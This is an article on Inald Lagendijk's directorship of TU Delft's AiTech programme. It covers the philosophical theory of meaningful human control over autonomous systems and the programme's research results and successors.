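# Inald Lagendijk's role in the TU Delft AI Initiative and AiTech

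## Lagendijk's posts and the idea of meaningful human control

Inald Lagendijk (born 1962) is a computer scientist at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands. From 2018 to 2021 he was scientific director of AiTech, a TU Delft research programme on designing and engineering autonomous systems that stay under meaningful human control. Meaningful human control requires that people, not only machines, stay in control of an autonomous system and morally responsible for what it does. The broader TU Delft AI Initiative coordinates research, education and innovation in AI, data and digitalisation across all eight faculties. The TU Delft AI Labs are 24 research groups that pair AI researchers with researchers from another field.

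Of these programmes, Lagendijk has a documented post only in AiTech. TU Delft's CV, *Prof.dr.ir. R.L. (Inald) Lagendijk*, gives the AiTech directorship with its dates and, in the version of November 2024, lists no post in the AI Initiative or the AI Labs. The omission is some evidence that Lagendijk held no such post, because the CV lists some three dozen positions, including minor ones such as external examiner at Trinity College Dublin and chair of a faculty career committee. A post that began after November 2024 would be missing. A second source for the AiTech directorship, written at the time, is a December 2019 item on the programme's TU Delft news page, which calls Lagendijk "our scientific director".

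### From blurred images to research policy

Lagendijk studied electrical engineering at TU Delft in the 1980s, before computer science was a separate field of study, and soon became interested in information theory. In ict-research.nl's *Coaching connector*, an interview published on 15 September 2025, he describes his research as one long attempt to find out which part of a mass of data is essential. His PhD was about recovering information from distorted images. He then worked on compression, studying what a picture must keep when a computer shrinks it to a small file. Because compressed films and music are easy to copy, he moved on to security, working on watermarking (hiding a mark in an image or video), fingerprinting, cryptography and privacy. The key publications on his CV follow the same order, from a 1990 paper on image deblurring to a 2013 article on homomorphic encryption, a way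 of computing with data while it stays encrypted.

Lagendijk presents the move into AI as a natural continuation of his earlier work. He points out that a neural network also compresses vast amounts of data, and that it is unclear how it selects what matters. This explains his interest in AI better than his interest in who answers for a machine's decisions, which probably owes more to his work on trust and responsible data use. In 2008 he gave a university lecture on "trustworthy virtuality", and from 2018 to 2021, the AiTech years, he also led a national project on the responsible use of big data.

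By then he had largely chosen to stop being a full-time researcher. He had become an assistant professor before finishing his PhD and a full professor by age 37. After ten years in that post, he told ict-research.nl, "you start looking for new challenges". Many younger researchers could supervise students and write papers at least as well as he could, but he had turned out to be good at drawing up strategic agendas and bringing parties together. From 2011 to 2018 he headed TU Delft's department of Intelligent Systems, and from 2015 until December 2024 he was "captain of science" of the national top team on ICT, a government-backed innovation body.

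In December 2017 the university made him Distinguished Professor in Computing-based Society, the fifth professor to hold the distinguished title. TU Delft's *Inald Lagendijk has been appointed Distinguished Professor* (2018) credits the appointment to his work designing and defining that focus area. So the appointment rewarded him for setting an agenda more than for any single result in signal processing. He became director of AiTech within about a year.

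His national AI posts belong to the same line of work. He was a member of the group behind AINED's *AI voor Nederland* (2018), a first step towards a national AI strategy. He then joined the Taskforce AI (2018–2019), which set up the Netherlands AI Coalition, a platform for companies, universities and government. The coalition's action agenda (Nederlandse AI Coalitie, 2019) lists the ICT top team among the organisations represented on the taskforce, and Lagendijk presumably held its seat. Since 2022 he has been on the board of AiNed, a public-private programme that merged with the coalition in January 2025. The coalition gives the programme's budget as 204.5 million euros.

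One of these posts directly concerned AiTech's subject. In 2019 Lagendijk chaired the committee that wrote the first national AI research agenda, AIREA-NL. The agenda, *Artificial Intelligence Research Agenda for the Netherlands* (van den Bosch, van Dijck et al., 2019), raises the question of how to achieve meaningful human control twice: once under how AI systems can deserve human trust, and once under the design of systems that respect values and norms. This does not show that Lagendijk, AiTech's director, brought the theme into national policy. He was one of twelve editors who wrote the draft jointly, and another, Aimee van Wynsberghe, was also at TU Delft.

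In *The Netherlands is losing ground in artificial intelligence*, a Cursor article on the new agenda, Lagendijk gives an example that is a fair introduction to meaningful human control. He says engineers can teach a self-driving car the rules of the road, but some norms and values are harder to instil in a system.

### Killer robots and the responsibility gap

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select and attack targets without human intervention. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini credit Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, with putting the idea at the centre of that debate. In a series of reports and policy papers, Article 36 argued that international law should require meaningful human control over every individual attack.

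Two TU Delft philosophers, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), then tried to work out what the phrase means. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* begins with the objections to autonomous weapons. Robots may be unable to tell combatants from civilians, or to judge whether an attack is proportionate. Some critics hold that it is wrong in principle to let a machine decide over life and death, however well it performs. And when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, there may be nobody who can be held responsible.

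That last problem, the responsibility gap, arises when an automated system causes harm and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. A legislature cannot close the gap simply by naming someone as responsible. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. If a law makes commanders answerable for a machine they could neither understand nor stop, the blame is unfair, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that courts may find the law hard to enforce.

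Keeping a person "in the loop", the usual proposal, is not enough either. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* lists the practical difficulties: the operator sees only part of the situation, has little time, and tends to accept whatever the machine proposes. More careful checking is an awkward solution because, as the paper also observes, a full human assessment takes a long time, which is why people bring in AI to help.

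### Control without a hand on the wheel

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven look for a better notion of control in the philosophy of free will, particularly in a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action when they have "guidance control" over it, which means that the process leading to the action responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic who sees someone outside in need of help and knows that helping is right, but cannot leave the house, fails the first condition. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons but fails the second condition, because those reasons are somebody else's.

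Fischer and Ravizza had in mind processes inside one person's head. The TU Delft philosophers' main change is to count the machine as part of the process through which people act. On this view, a person who isn't steering at the moment of action can still be in control in the sense that matters for responsibility, even from far away in space and time and through many layers of software. Their theory is compatibilist, meaning that it holds people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causal explanations. It therefore does not treat every delegation of a decision to a machine as a loss of responsibility.

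The result is a pair of necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition when its behaviour responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. For example, when a self-driving car comes up behind a cyclist, the relevant reason is to avoid injuring the cyclist. If the car slows down, that alone does not establish tracking, since it might have slowed for a shadow.

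The test, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is about what would happen if things were different. For the car it comes to two conditionals:

- If there were a cyclist ahead, the system would register a cyclist.
- If there were no cyclist ahead, the system would not register one.

Both have to hold across a good range of situations (rain, dusk, an odd-looking bicycle), not only on the day of the test. One well-known classifier, for example, learned to separate photographs of wolves and huskies without error, but it relied on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures and would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A car that recognised cyclists by their bright jackets would have the same defect, and a test with brightly dressed cyclists would never reveal it. In a fatal crash in 2016, a car in autonomous mode mistook a large white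 truck for sky.

The car must respond to its controllers' reasons as well as get the facts right. If the authorities gave cyclists priority on that street, a car that tracks those reasons would change its behaviour accordingly. As *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains, classic control theory concentrates on the causal link between a controller and a machine, while tracking concerns how far the machine's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons and goals.

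The definition requires only that the reasons be human, so they may belong to the user, designers, legislators or policy-makers. For cars, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose that the system should always comply with the traffic rules that society sets through its public authorities, and sometimes with unwritten conventions between road users, but possibly not with one driver's private interpretation of them. A car can thus be under meaningful human control even when it refuses to speed for a passenger in a hurry.

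If a vehicle cannot deal safely with cyclists, the city can also satisfy the condition by giving it a separate lane without cyclists, which is cheaper than building a more capable car.

### Tracing

The familiar example of tracing is the drunk driver, who cannot make responsible decisions at the time of the accident but is still responsible because the accident traces back to an earlier choice to drink and drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to cases involving several people and a machine. At least one of the people who design, program, deploy or use the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects.

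The tracing condition requires the same person to have both the understanding and the sense of responsibility. Suppose the self-driving car needs a human driver to take over in difficult moments. Its engineers know that the cameras perform badly in low sun, but they regard the road as the driver's business. The driver accepts responsibility for the road but believes that the car detects everything. If the car then hits the cyclist, nobody has met the condition, because the engineers lacked the sense of responsibility and the driver lacked the understanding. The philosophers' own version involves programmers and military commanders, and they conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap, although everyone involved meant well.

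They see the remedy partly in institutions. For a car with assisted cruise control, this means finding out whether drivers are in practice able and motivated to supervise the system as the rules require, and perhaps introducing new forms of training and licensing if they are not. Designers have duties too. Van den Hoven had argued earlier that pilots should check beforehand whether their cockpit will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency. Designers must then make such a check possible. If a pilot fails through no fault of their own, the responsibility may trace back to people further up the chain. Tracing is therefore meant to ensure that someone is in a position to prevent a crash, as well as to identify a culprit afterwards.

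### What the two conditions leave open

A system can pass both tests and still be used to do wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The weapon responds to the commander's bad reasons, and the attack can be traced to someone who fully understands what the weapon does, so it is under meaningful human control even though it is unlawful. They openly accept that such control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

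The example also raises a difficulty for the definition of tracking. If the "relevant" reasons can be those of a commander who is breaking the law, much depends on who decides what is relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people who agree on the condition may still disagree on whether a given system meets it, because they disagree about the norms the system should follow. How much responsiveness is enough also depends on context. They suggest that a care robot should react more readily to a user's distress than a robot in a shop. In law, meaningful human control has remained relatively vague and contested, according to *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (October 2025).

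This is an unusual kind of specification for an engineer because it covers the car, the street and the driver's training together and sets no numerical threshold for any of them. Lagendijk did not help write the paper, which is the work of the two philosophers alone. It appeared in February 2018, the year TU Delft launched AiTech, and van den Hoven later worked in the programme.

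## How AiTech was set up and what it aimed to do

AiTech grew out of a national programme on digitalisation. On 5 September 2016 the Association of Universities in the Netherlands (VSNU) published *The Digital Society*, a statement on how the country could remain a pioneer in digital technology, according to a notice by Japan's National Diet Library. A research programme of the same name followed. Maastricht University's *Sally Wyatt to coordinate VSNU 'Digital Society' initiative* reports that all Dutch universities committed money and people to it, and that Lagendijk became one of its three national coordinators, with Maarten de Rijke of the University of Amsterdam and Sally Wyatt of Maastricht. The universities gave the education minister the programme's research agenda on 23 November 2017, according to Leiden University's *VSNU presents Digital Society research agenda* (2017). Its seven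 themes ranged from health to safety and security. None was about keeping control of AI, though responsible data science was the closest to AiTech's subject.

That subject came from Delft. Karel Luyben, then rector of TU Delft, asked Lagendijk and the ethicist Jeroen van den Hoven whether and how the university could play a part in the national programme. He must have asked before January 2018, when Tim van der Hagen became rector.

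The main source for AiTech's founding is *Human control of artificial intelligence*, a Delta article by the science editor Jos Wassink that first ran in the October issue of the university's alumni magazine, Delft Outlook. The year is almost certainly 2018. Wassink writes that the national programme started two years earlier and that the university is still recruiting AiTech's researchers, whose application deadline was 26 August 2018. The magazine's October 2018 issue also carried an interview about AI with the Delft computer scientist Catholijn Jonker, which the Delft Design for Values Institute reposted that month as *In Search of the Logic of Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

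To answer Luyben's question, Lagendijk and van den Hoven walked around campus and talked to researchers. They found AI in decision-support programs, robots, drones and nearly self-driving cars. The researchers were enthusiastic, but when the two professors pressed them, most were not entirely sure how their systems worked or what would happen if the input or processing contained an error.

The account is anecdotal. Wassink does not say how many interviews there were, and the story presumably comes from the professors themselves. But it is directly relevant to the tracing condition, because if researchers at a technical university were unsure about their own systems, there might be nobody with the understanding that the condition requires.

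### From codes of conduct to engineering

Lagendijk told Delta that during the tour everyone wanted to know how to keep control, understand what a system was doing and justify its decisions. Many people were already working on the legal, ethical and social questions, and institutions were issuing codes of conduct in the style of "thou shalt". He concluded that few were asking how research, design and engineering could achieve what the codes required.

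TU Delft's call for researchers, which the Delft Design for Values Institute republished as *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Intelligent Systems* (2018), describes AiTech's mission as creating technologies for managing autonomous systems so that these could meet principles of transparency, accountability, ethical alignment and legal compliance. This puts the mission in engineering terms, since an engineer who has to make a system's decisions fair needs a property to build and a way to test for it.

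One topic in the call was extending machine-learning methods to include constraints from ethical principles, such as fairness, and from data-protection law. A learning algorithm ordinarily searches for the settings that produce the fewest errors, and a constraint limits that search to settings that also meet a given requirement. Adding such constraints is an example of value by design, which means building values such as justice, security or human control into a system's technical design instead of adding rules afterwards. Other suggested topics were ways to extract explainable knowledge from what a machine has learned, methods for designing teams of human and artificial partners, and metrics for human control.

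In a later lecture to the Bataafsch Society, reported by Wassink in *'AI system should know its own limits'*, Lagendijk said that every AI system makes mistakes, which may be amusing when it sorts apples from pears but much less so when it selects job candidates. He therefore wanted engineers to build systems that recognise when a task falls outside their domain and hand the decision to a responsible person. He added that no system could yet do this.

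Even a system with that ability would meet only part of the requirement. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024) point out in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* that a driver may have too little time to react when a car's automation gives up control. The engineer therefore has to consider the person who takes over the decision as well as the machine.

Lagendijk gave Delta no figures to support his claim that the technical side had received little attention, and in a narrow sense engineers had worked on human control for years. David Abbink, a Delft mechanical engineer who later joined AiTech, had written his 2006 doctoral thesis on haptic support for drivers, which lets them feel through the controls how they are following the car ahead. The thesis contributed to a Nissan driver-assistance system, according to *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence*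 (2018), Knowledge4Innovation's programme for a debate at the European Parliament. Van den Hoven had worked on "Design for Values", a framework for bringing society's values into technology. Lagendijk's claim is more convincing if it means that the link between these two kinds of work had received little attention. Engineers can build a system that helps a driver follow another car without settling who is responsible when it fails, and they can't work out from a theory of responsibility how hard the pedal should push back.

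The call also presented human control as the key to offsetting the unforeseen shortcomings of AI and robotics. Abbink and colleagues are more cautious. They note that giving machines more independence can improve safety, since a self-driving car cannot be drunk, and they ask designers to weigh human control against autonomy in each setting.

### Eight researchers, two years, two million euros

Eight postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts who recently finished a PhD) were to work on meaningful human control for two years. They would come from four faculties: computer science and electrical engineering; technology, policy and management; industrial design; and mechanical engineering. Each would divide their time between two faculties and the AiTech Centre on campus, supervised by a professor from each faculty.

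AiTech had 2 million euros, half from the university's Executive Board and half from the participating faculties. That is 125,000 euros for each of the sixteen postdoc-years, including whatever the programme spent on its other activities. The Board also instigated the programme, according to the Delft Design for Values Institute's copy of the call. Credit for founding AiTech therefore belongs partly to the university's leadership, though Lagendijk and van den Hoven supplied the subject and the diagnosis.

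Applicants had to propose their own projects, and Delta lists three criteria for them:

- The project must raise awareness of human control of applied AI.
- The researcher must draw up criteria for what human control involves in the particular case, and be able to quantify it.
- The research must lead to a technical application.

The second criterion was the most demanding. The philosophers' theory included no numerical thresholds, so a postdoc would have to set one, or at least choose something to measure and defend the choice.

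An example in Delta's article shows how hard that could be. In the near future, the grid may be unable to charge every electric car as soon as its owner plugs it in. A charging system must then decide who goes first: the customer with a premium subscription, the neighbour who is a doctor, or the woman across the road who starts work early. Elisa Giaccardi, a professor of interactive media design, was studying how such a system could decide and how to convince users that its decisions were fair. Waiting time is easy to measure, but it would not be enough to measure human control, because a system with short average waits could still follow an order of priority that no one in the street would accept.

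The article also describes a navigation aid for people with impaired vision, which the computer scientist Birna van Riemsdijk was working on. It has to help someone catch a bus one day and cross the road the next, and adapt when that person departs from routine. Control here depends largely on whether the software follows what one user wants at that moment, whereas at the charging station several users want incompatible things. A single measure would probably not suit both cases, which is a good reason to ask each researcher to define human control for a particular application.

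The article's third example is a self-driving car that brakes suddenly for a bump in the road and is hit by the car behind. The road builder, the manufacturer, the software developer or the driver behind might be responsible. Delta explains tracking as knowing what the user wants, and tracing as working out afterwards what happened. Both explanations are looser than the philosophers' definitions. A data recorder would meet Delta's definition of tracing, for example, but not van den Hoven's, which depends on what people understood before the accident.

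AiTech called itself a "mission-driven research initiative", a model that Delta credits to the economist Mariana Mazzucato. The organisers set a distant goal and, within the three criteria, let researchers plan their own way towards it, even in competition with one another. The model suited a subject where nobody yet knew what a good solution would look like. It fitted less well with the call for applications, which promised that the postdocs would work collectively in a growing team.

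Lagendijk and AiTech's secretary, Luuk Mur, stressed that anyone connected with the field could take part. By autumn 2019 the programme was inviting researchers and students to weekly meetings called AiTech Agora.

### The team

The founding team had one professor from each of the four faculties. Lagendijk represented computer science and van den Hoven the ethics of information technology. Giaccardi then joined from industrial design and Martijn Wisse from mechanical engineering.

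Within a year Abbink, from Wisse's faculty, was presenting the engineering side of the programme, and in October 2019 TU Delft's news page called him a core team member. Wisse is not listed in the programme of the 2019 symposium or as an author of *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), a joint paper from December 2021. Abbink may have taken his place, though neither document gives a date or reason for a change.

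The 2021 author list also gives an AiTech affiliation for Jonker, the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp, Deborah Forster and Geert-Jan Houben, though an affiliation on a paper does not make someone a member of the core team. Houben had led the responsible data science theme in the national Digital Society programme, according to Leiden-Delft-Erasmus' *Inald Lagendijk*, so he and Lagendijk had already worked together on the programme from which AiTech came. Alessandro Bozzon, who works on human-computer interaction and data science, gave a talk as a new team member in May 2022, after Lagendijk's directorship had ended. In the announcement, TU Delft's *AiTech Agora* (2022), Bozzon described himself as a novice in meaningful human control.

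### How the disciplines divided the problem

AiTech introduced itself to other researchers at a one-day symposium in Delft on 26 September 2019. Lagendijk opened the day and closed it with a talk on "moving forward". According to TU Delft's *AiTech Symposium* (2019), the organisers had planned three keynotes, one each on design, engineering, and "philosophy, society and ethics". The final programme, TU Delft's *1st AiTech Symposium*, lists outside keynotes only for design and engineering. Van den Hoven and Santoni de Sio covered philosophy themselves in a talk on ethics and AI from the perspective of meaningful human control.

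The philosophers' role was to define control and responsibility and to say when people have them. After them that morning, AiTech researchers Evgeni Aizenberg and Luciano Cavalcante Siebert spoke, Aizenberg on designing AI for human rights and Cavalcante Siebert on uncertainty as a driving force towards meaningful human control.

Among the designers, Giaccardi discussed how hard it is to maintain control over autonomous systems in unpredictable daily life. Maria Luce Lupetti spoke about the narratives surrounding such systems and about using physical artefacts to explore what different narratives would imply for design. Delft Design for Values Institute's *Videos 1st AiTech Symposium on Meaningful Human Control Now Online* summarises both talks and credits the two speakers with co-organising the event.

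Abbink opened the engineers' part. In the abstract for his European Parliament talk ten months earlier, he had asked what human control is, how to design for it and what consequences the designs have. He saw communication as a major bottleneck, since people have to understand what a robot can do and intends to do in a given situation, and the robot has to understand the same about them. His solutions varied with the robot's degree of autonomy. A robot under direct control should feel like an extension of the body. Under shared control, person and machine should adapt to each other, and a more intelligent robot should cooperate as a team-mate. He ended with the problem of how a whole society can stay in control of large numbers of robots and AI agents.

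The other engineering talks were about narrower questions. Erwin Boer's keynote was about when an autonomous vehicle should involve a human in safety-critical situations, Niek Beckers spoke about quantifying users' trust, and Arkady Zgonnikov spoke about the predictability of interactions between people and AI. Trust and predictability can be measured, as AiTech's second criterion required, but neither is the same as control, since a driver who wrongly believes that a car detects everything trusts it completely and controls it badly.

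AiTech's mission included legal compliance, but law was not one of the three perspectives. Abbink and colleagues later gave lawyers the separate role of developing legal frameworks that preserve responsibility.

In two interactive sessions, speakers and audience analysed examples of AI failures to discuss what meaningful human control means, so the definition was still open a year after recruitment began. AiTech had fewer projects than planned. TU Delft's *1st AiTech Symposium - an impression* mentions five, while the original plan was for eight postdocs. The five projects match the five junior AiTech researchers on the programme (Aizenberg, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti, Beckers and Zgonnikov). The university gave no reason for the difference, and more researchers may have joined later.

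The smaller number of projects made the target that Lagendijk had set in 2018 harder to reach. He told Delta that he would be delighted if, after two years, AiTech had four or five examples in which it had defined meaningful human control more clearly and built it into technical systems. With five projects instead of eight, nearly all of them had to succeed, rather than about half. Lagendijk considered it the university's task "not just to issue warnings; but also to develop solutions", and the university hoped that the results would guide governments and companies planning to use AI.

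## What AiTech's research produced and what followed

AiTech's main publication is the paper by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, published as a preprint in December 2021 and in the journal *AI and Ethics* in 2022. Its 13 authors set out to make the philosophers' tracking and tracing conditions usable for designers. The five junior researchers from the 2019 symposium share first authorship. Lagendijk is listed last, which would suit a programme director, but the author order does not show which ideas were his.

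The paper starts from a goal, meaningful human control, and a principle meant to achieve it, tracking and tracing. The researchers did not know what to build, so they brainstormed solutions, sorted them into themes and condensed the themes into four properties. The paper applies these properties to two imagined systems and reports no experiment.

One is a car that can complete a whole trip by itself in normal conditions. Its driver may let go of the wheel but must stay alert and take over when the car shows a message and sounds an alarm. The car does not monitor the driver's state, and the manufacturer's advertising stresses how autonomous it is.

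The other is a hiring system. Applicants record answers to an employer's questions, and software scores them by linking their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice to traits such as creativity and conscientiousness. It was trained on video interviews with current employees and their annual performance reviews. Everyone who scores above a threshold set by the employer advances to the next round. Applicants never see their scores, and nobody, including the employer, gets an explanation of them.

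### A domain with moral limits

The first property is that the system has an explicit "moral operational design domain" and the AI stays inside it. In the car industry, an operational design domain is the conditions, such as types of road and weather, in which the automation should work. Outside those conditions, the human driver is responsible. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues extend the idea to cover what a system ought to do as well as what it can do. A hammer can be used as a weapon but shouldn't be, and everybody knows the user is to blame if it is. With AI this is often much less clear, so designers have to state the limits explicitly.

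A designer must therefore find out which moral reasons matter in the setting, through interviews, workshops and past cases, and then build in something that keeps the system within bounds. Physical bounds are easier than moral ones. Geofencing keeps a vehicle inside a mapped area, and flight envelope protection blocks commands that would take an aircraft outside its operating limits. For moral bounds, engineers can try to guarantee that bad outcomes stay below a set probability, but the authors doubt that such guarantees would always hold in the real world. People also disagree about where the bounds lie. The authors conclude that humans, not the AI, must decide when to depart from them, and that humans may decide not to use AI at all.

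For the car, the relevant reasons include safety, shorter journeys and independence for older people. In hiring, the employer may want less discrimination and more applicants, while applicants want a say in how they present themselves. A designer who consulted only the employer would miss the applicants' reason, and the software in the scenario, which infers people's character from their faces, does not seem to account for it. The original theory did not specify whose reasons count. Writing down the moral domain does not settle that question, but it lets other people see the designer's answer and object to it.

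### Compatible pictures of the situation

People and AI must also have appropriate and compatible representations of the system and its context. A representation here is a working picture of the task, who does what, and what each party can and cannot do. In the paper's example of a dangerous mismatch, a driver believes that the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control. The advertising in the scenario makes this mistake more likely.

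The designer has to decide what each side needs to know about the other. When a pedestrian steps onto the road, the car may need only the person's position and path, or it may also need an estimate of their age and intentions. In hiring, competence is difficult to define because teamwork and creativity mean different things in different jobs. Applicants, the employer and the software therefore need to use the same definitions for the job in question. The software in the scenario based its model of a good employee on performance reviews that applicants have presumably never seen.

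People can build an understanding of a machine through training or a well-designed interface, but giving the machine an accurate understanding of people is harder. One method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's goals from observed behaviour. The authors think it is probably insufficient by itself because it assumes that people plan rationally, which they systematically fail to do.

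### Ability, authority and responsibility

The third property is that the relevant people and AI agents have enough ability and authority to control the system for the people to act on their responsibility. The authors take the relation between these terms from earlier work by Frank Flemisch and colleagues on human–machine systems:

$$\text{ability} \ge \text{authority} \ge \text{responsibility}$$

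Nobody should have authority over a task they cannot perform, or responsibility for a task they have no authority over. Machines can have ability and authority, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues reserve responsibility for humans.

The rule is meant to prevent organisations from using people as scapegoats. The driver in the scenario has full authority and is free to steer, brake or take over at any time. The driver's ability is less certain, because attention wanders, skills fade with disuse, and an alarm in the last second leaves no time to react. Because the car does not monitor the driver, it may hand over control to someone who cannot drive safely at that moment. The employer has a similar problem, because a manager who signs off the software's list has the final say but little ability to judge the scores without an explanation of them.

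The designer has to establish what people can realistically do and adjust the rest to it. The system can call the driver's attention back earlier or move to a safe fallback state, and the organisation can train its users. Another option is shared control, in which human and machine act on the controls together, as in Abbink's work on haptic support for drivers. However, drivers with intelligent steering assistance may start to speed. This is probably the easiest of the four properties to test, because researchers can measure how long a distracted driver needs to regain control.

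### Links between machine actions and human decisions

Finally, there must be explicit links between the AI's actions and the actions of humans who are aware of their moral responsibility. Someone who makes a morally significant decision about a system's design or use should know at the time that they are responsible for it, even if a machine will carry it out (the forward link). After any outcome, it should be easy to identify the human decisions that led to it (the backward link).

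An organisation must therefore log such decisions. The paper acknowledges that this may demand more than the original tracing condition, which required a person with the right understanding but not a record that an outsider could check. The backward link is roughly what Delta called tracing, and the forward link adds what Delta's version left out.

The paper illustrates the forward link with a car that recognises an accident and pulls off the road. The car should then remind its driver of the duty to help any victims. In hiring, the system should explain a score by connecting what the applicant did in the interview to what the job requires. For the backward link, a rejected applicant's complaint should lead to the people who set the threshold and chose the performance reviews as training data. This is difficult when many people and several interacting technologies contribute to one result,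 and the paper offers no general solution.

### How much control is enough

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues regard all four properties as necessary but not sufficient for meaningful human control. Each property comes in degrees, and a system that completely lacks one is not under such control, but they leave open how much of each a given system needs. They state that the properties do not translate directly into design guidelines, because the right metrics and algorithms depend on the system.

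The joint paper does not quantify human control for the car or the hiring system, although AiTech's criteria called for individual projects to do so. It is more useful as a list of questions, with references to existing engineering methods that may help answer them. A design team could use the list to find real faults in a system, as the two scenarios show, but not to certify that the system is good enough.

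### From a right to a requirement

*Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020), the programme's other substantial publication, covers in more detail how to find out what people want from a system. It starts from dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity, four values in the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and proposes a way of turning such values into technical and organisational requirements, a form of value by design.

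The tool is a values hierarchy with three levels. The top level is a value, such as privacy. The second level consists of norms, the properties a system needs to support that value in a particular setting. For privacy, these might be informed consent, confidentiality and a right to erasure. The third level turns each norm into a requirement that engineers can implement. Informed consent becomes an opt-in that requires explicit permission, and confidentiality becomes homomorphic encryption, the subject of Lagendijk's 2013 article.

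None of these steps follows by logic alone. The same norms may be the wrong interpretation of privacy in another setting, so the method depends on the people affected. Designers interview and observe them, show them prototypes and present imagined scenarios of how the system might go wrong. What the designers learn may lead them to revise the hierarchy, and they then repeat the process. Because every requirement has a stated reason, a participant who disagrees can point to the exact step that seems wrong.

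One of the paper's examples is a university that wants software to plan students' courses. Human advisers match courses to grades and specialisations, but they also help students discover new interests and support them in anxious moments. The university might therefore automate only the matching and leave the rest to human advisers. Aizenberg and van den Hoven hold that if no design meets an important norm, the responsible choice is to reject AI for that purpose, much as a regulator would reject an unsafe aeroplane.

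They describe the result as a roadmap and leave some large practical questions open: who chooses the participants, how to tell whether those participants agree, and when a team has repeated the steps enough times. A company could therefore follow the steps with a badly chosen group and produce a well-organized hierarchy of the wrong requirements.

### Systems that know their limits

Lagendijk's own public account of the engineering problem, in his Bataafsch Society lecture "Engineering Meaningful Human Control", was narrower. He called for systems that hand over decisions outside their domain. Wassink dates the lecture only to "last Monday", but his report mentions the Netherlands AI Coalition, which began in 2019. Lagendijk therefore spoke in that year or later, probably while he was still director of AiTech.

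His proposal overlaps most with the moral operational design domain, since a system can't recognise the edge of its domain unless somebody has defined that domain. But Lagendijk proposed that the machine detect the edge, whereas the joint paper leaves the moral boundary to human judgement. Both may be right, but about different boundaries. Software can sometimes detect that new data no longer resemble its training data, and the joint paper recommends methods for this. Software is much less likely to detect that scoring applicants by their facial expressions is unfair.

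The other three properties are requirements for a successful handover. The person must have the time and skill to take the decision, both sides must know who is now in charge, and the person must realise that the responsibility is theirs.

AI agents still only partly have the ability that Lagendijk found missing. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested whether agents built on 17 frontier models recognise when not to act, and the best agent reached 59.5% accuracy on 263 paired tasks. Recognising when not to act was largely independent of skill at solving tasks, so more capable models will not necessarily do it better.

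### Results against Lagendijk's target

Lagendijk had hoped to see a sharper definition of human control built into a technical system. The items on the programme's TU Delft news page from October 2019 to July 2022 include no clear case of this. The four properties are concepts, and the human rights roadmap is a method. A workshop paper that Cavalcante Siebert presented in May 2020, on estimating values and norms with more confidence, is also about a method.

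The closest AiTech's research came to a product was a job-search platform that Jeroen ter Haar Romenij designed for a master's project in 2020. The design lets job seekers explore vacancies by task, so that they and employers can express their preferences in the same terms. This offers a practical way to define what competence means in a particular job. However, the university does not describe the platform as a running service, and it was meant more to improve communication than to provide control over an autonomous system.

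Individual researchers may have built prototypes that the news page doesn't mention. Mondai House of AI's *Symposium and Opening Centre for Meaningful Human Control*, an event page from 2024, also credits AiTech and other initiatives with influencing Dutch and EU policy documents, but doesn't name them. On this evidence, AiTech did better at the first half of Lagendijk's target, a clearer definition, than at the second. That is a respectable result for a programme with five junior researchers, but Lagendijk had wanted engineering to catch up with the codes of conduct, and most of AiTech's publications are still about how engineers should think about the problem.

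### The centre, the handbook and the work of 2025

The research continued, apparently without Lagendijk. On 1 October 2024 TU Delft opened a Centre for Meaningful Human Control, with Abbink as scientific director and Cavalcante Siebert and Zgonnikov as co-directors. All three had written the joint paper with Lagendijk. The opening programme does not list him as a director, speaker or member of the research team, and no other source on the centre, the handbook or the 2025 work describes him as involved.

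According to its *Meaningful Human Control Center*, the new Centre for Meaningful Human Control brings together the expertise of AiTech and a separate Delft project on automated driving. It also aims to connect academics with practitioners. Speakers at its opening included a member of the European Parliament and a specialist from the Dutch vehicle authority.

The university launched a research handbook on the same day. Abbink and colleagues describe its three perspectives as philosophy and ethics, law and governance, and design and engineering. Law had not been one of the main perspectives at AiTech's 2019 symposium.

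The centre also invited a critic, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, to give a keynote. According to Mondai House of AI, he argued that knowledge matters more for responsibility than the power to intervene, and that people should know when an AI outperforms them and commit to deferring to it. This argument is a serious problem for a design that keeps a driver ready to overrule a car that drives better than they do. It is less of a problem for the original theory, which requires understanding and lets people be in control without intervening.

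A more common objection is that the concept is too abstract to guide design. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025), Calvert, a transport researcher at TU Delft, quotes Ekelhof's remark from the debate on autonomous weapons that "abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore the operational context". Calvert replies that the concept's breadth is a strength because it covers everyone who influences a system, and that engineers can apply it if they have principles and a framework to follow.

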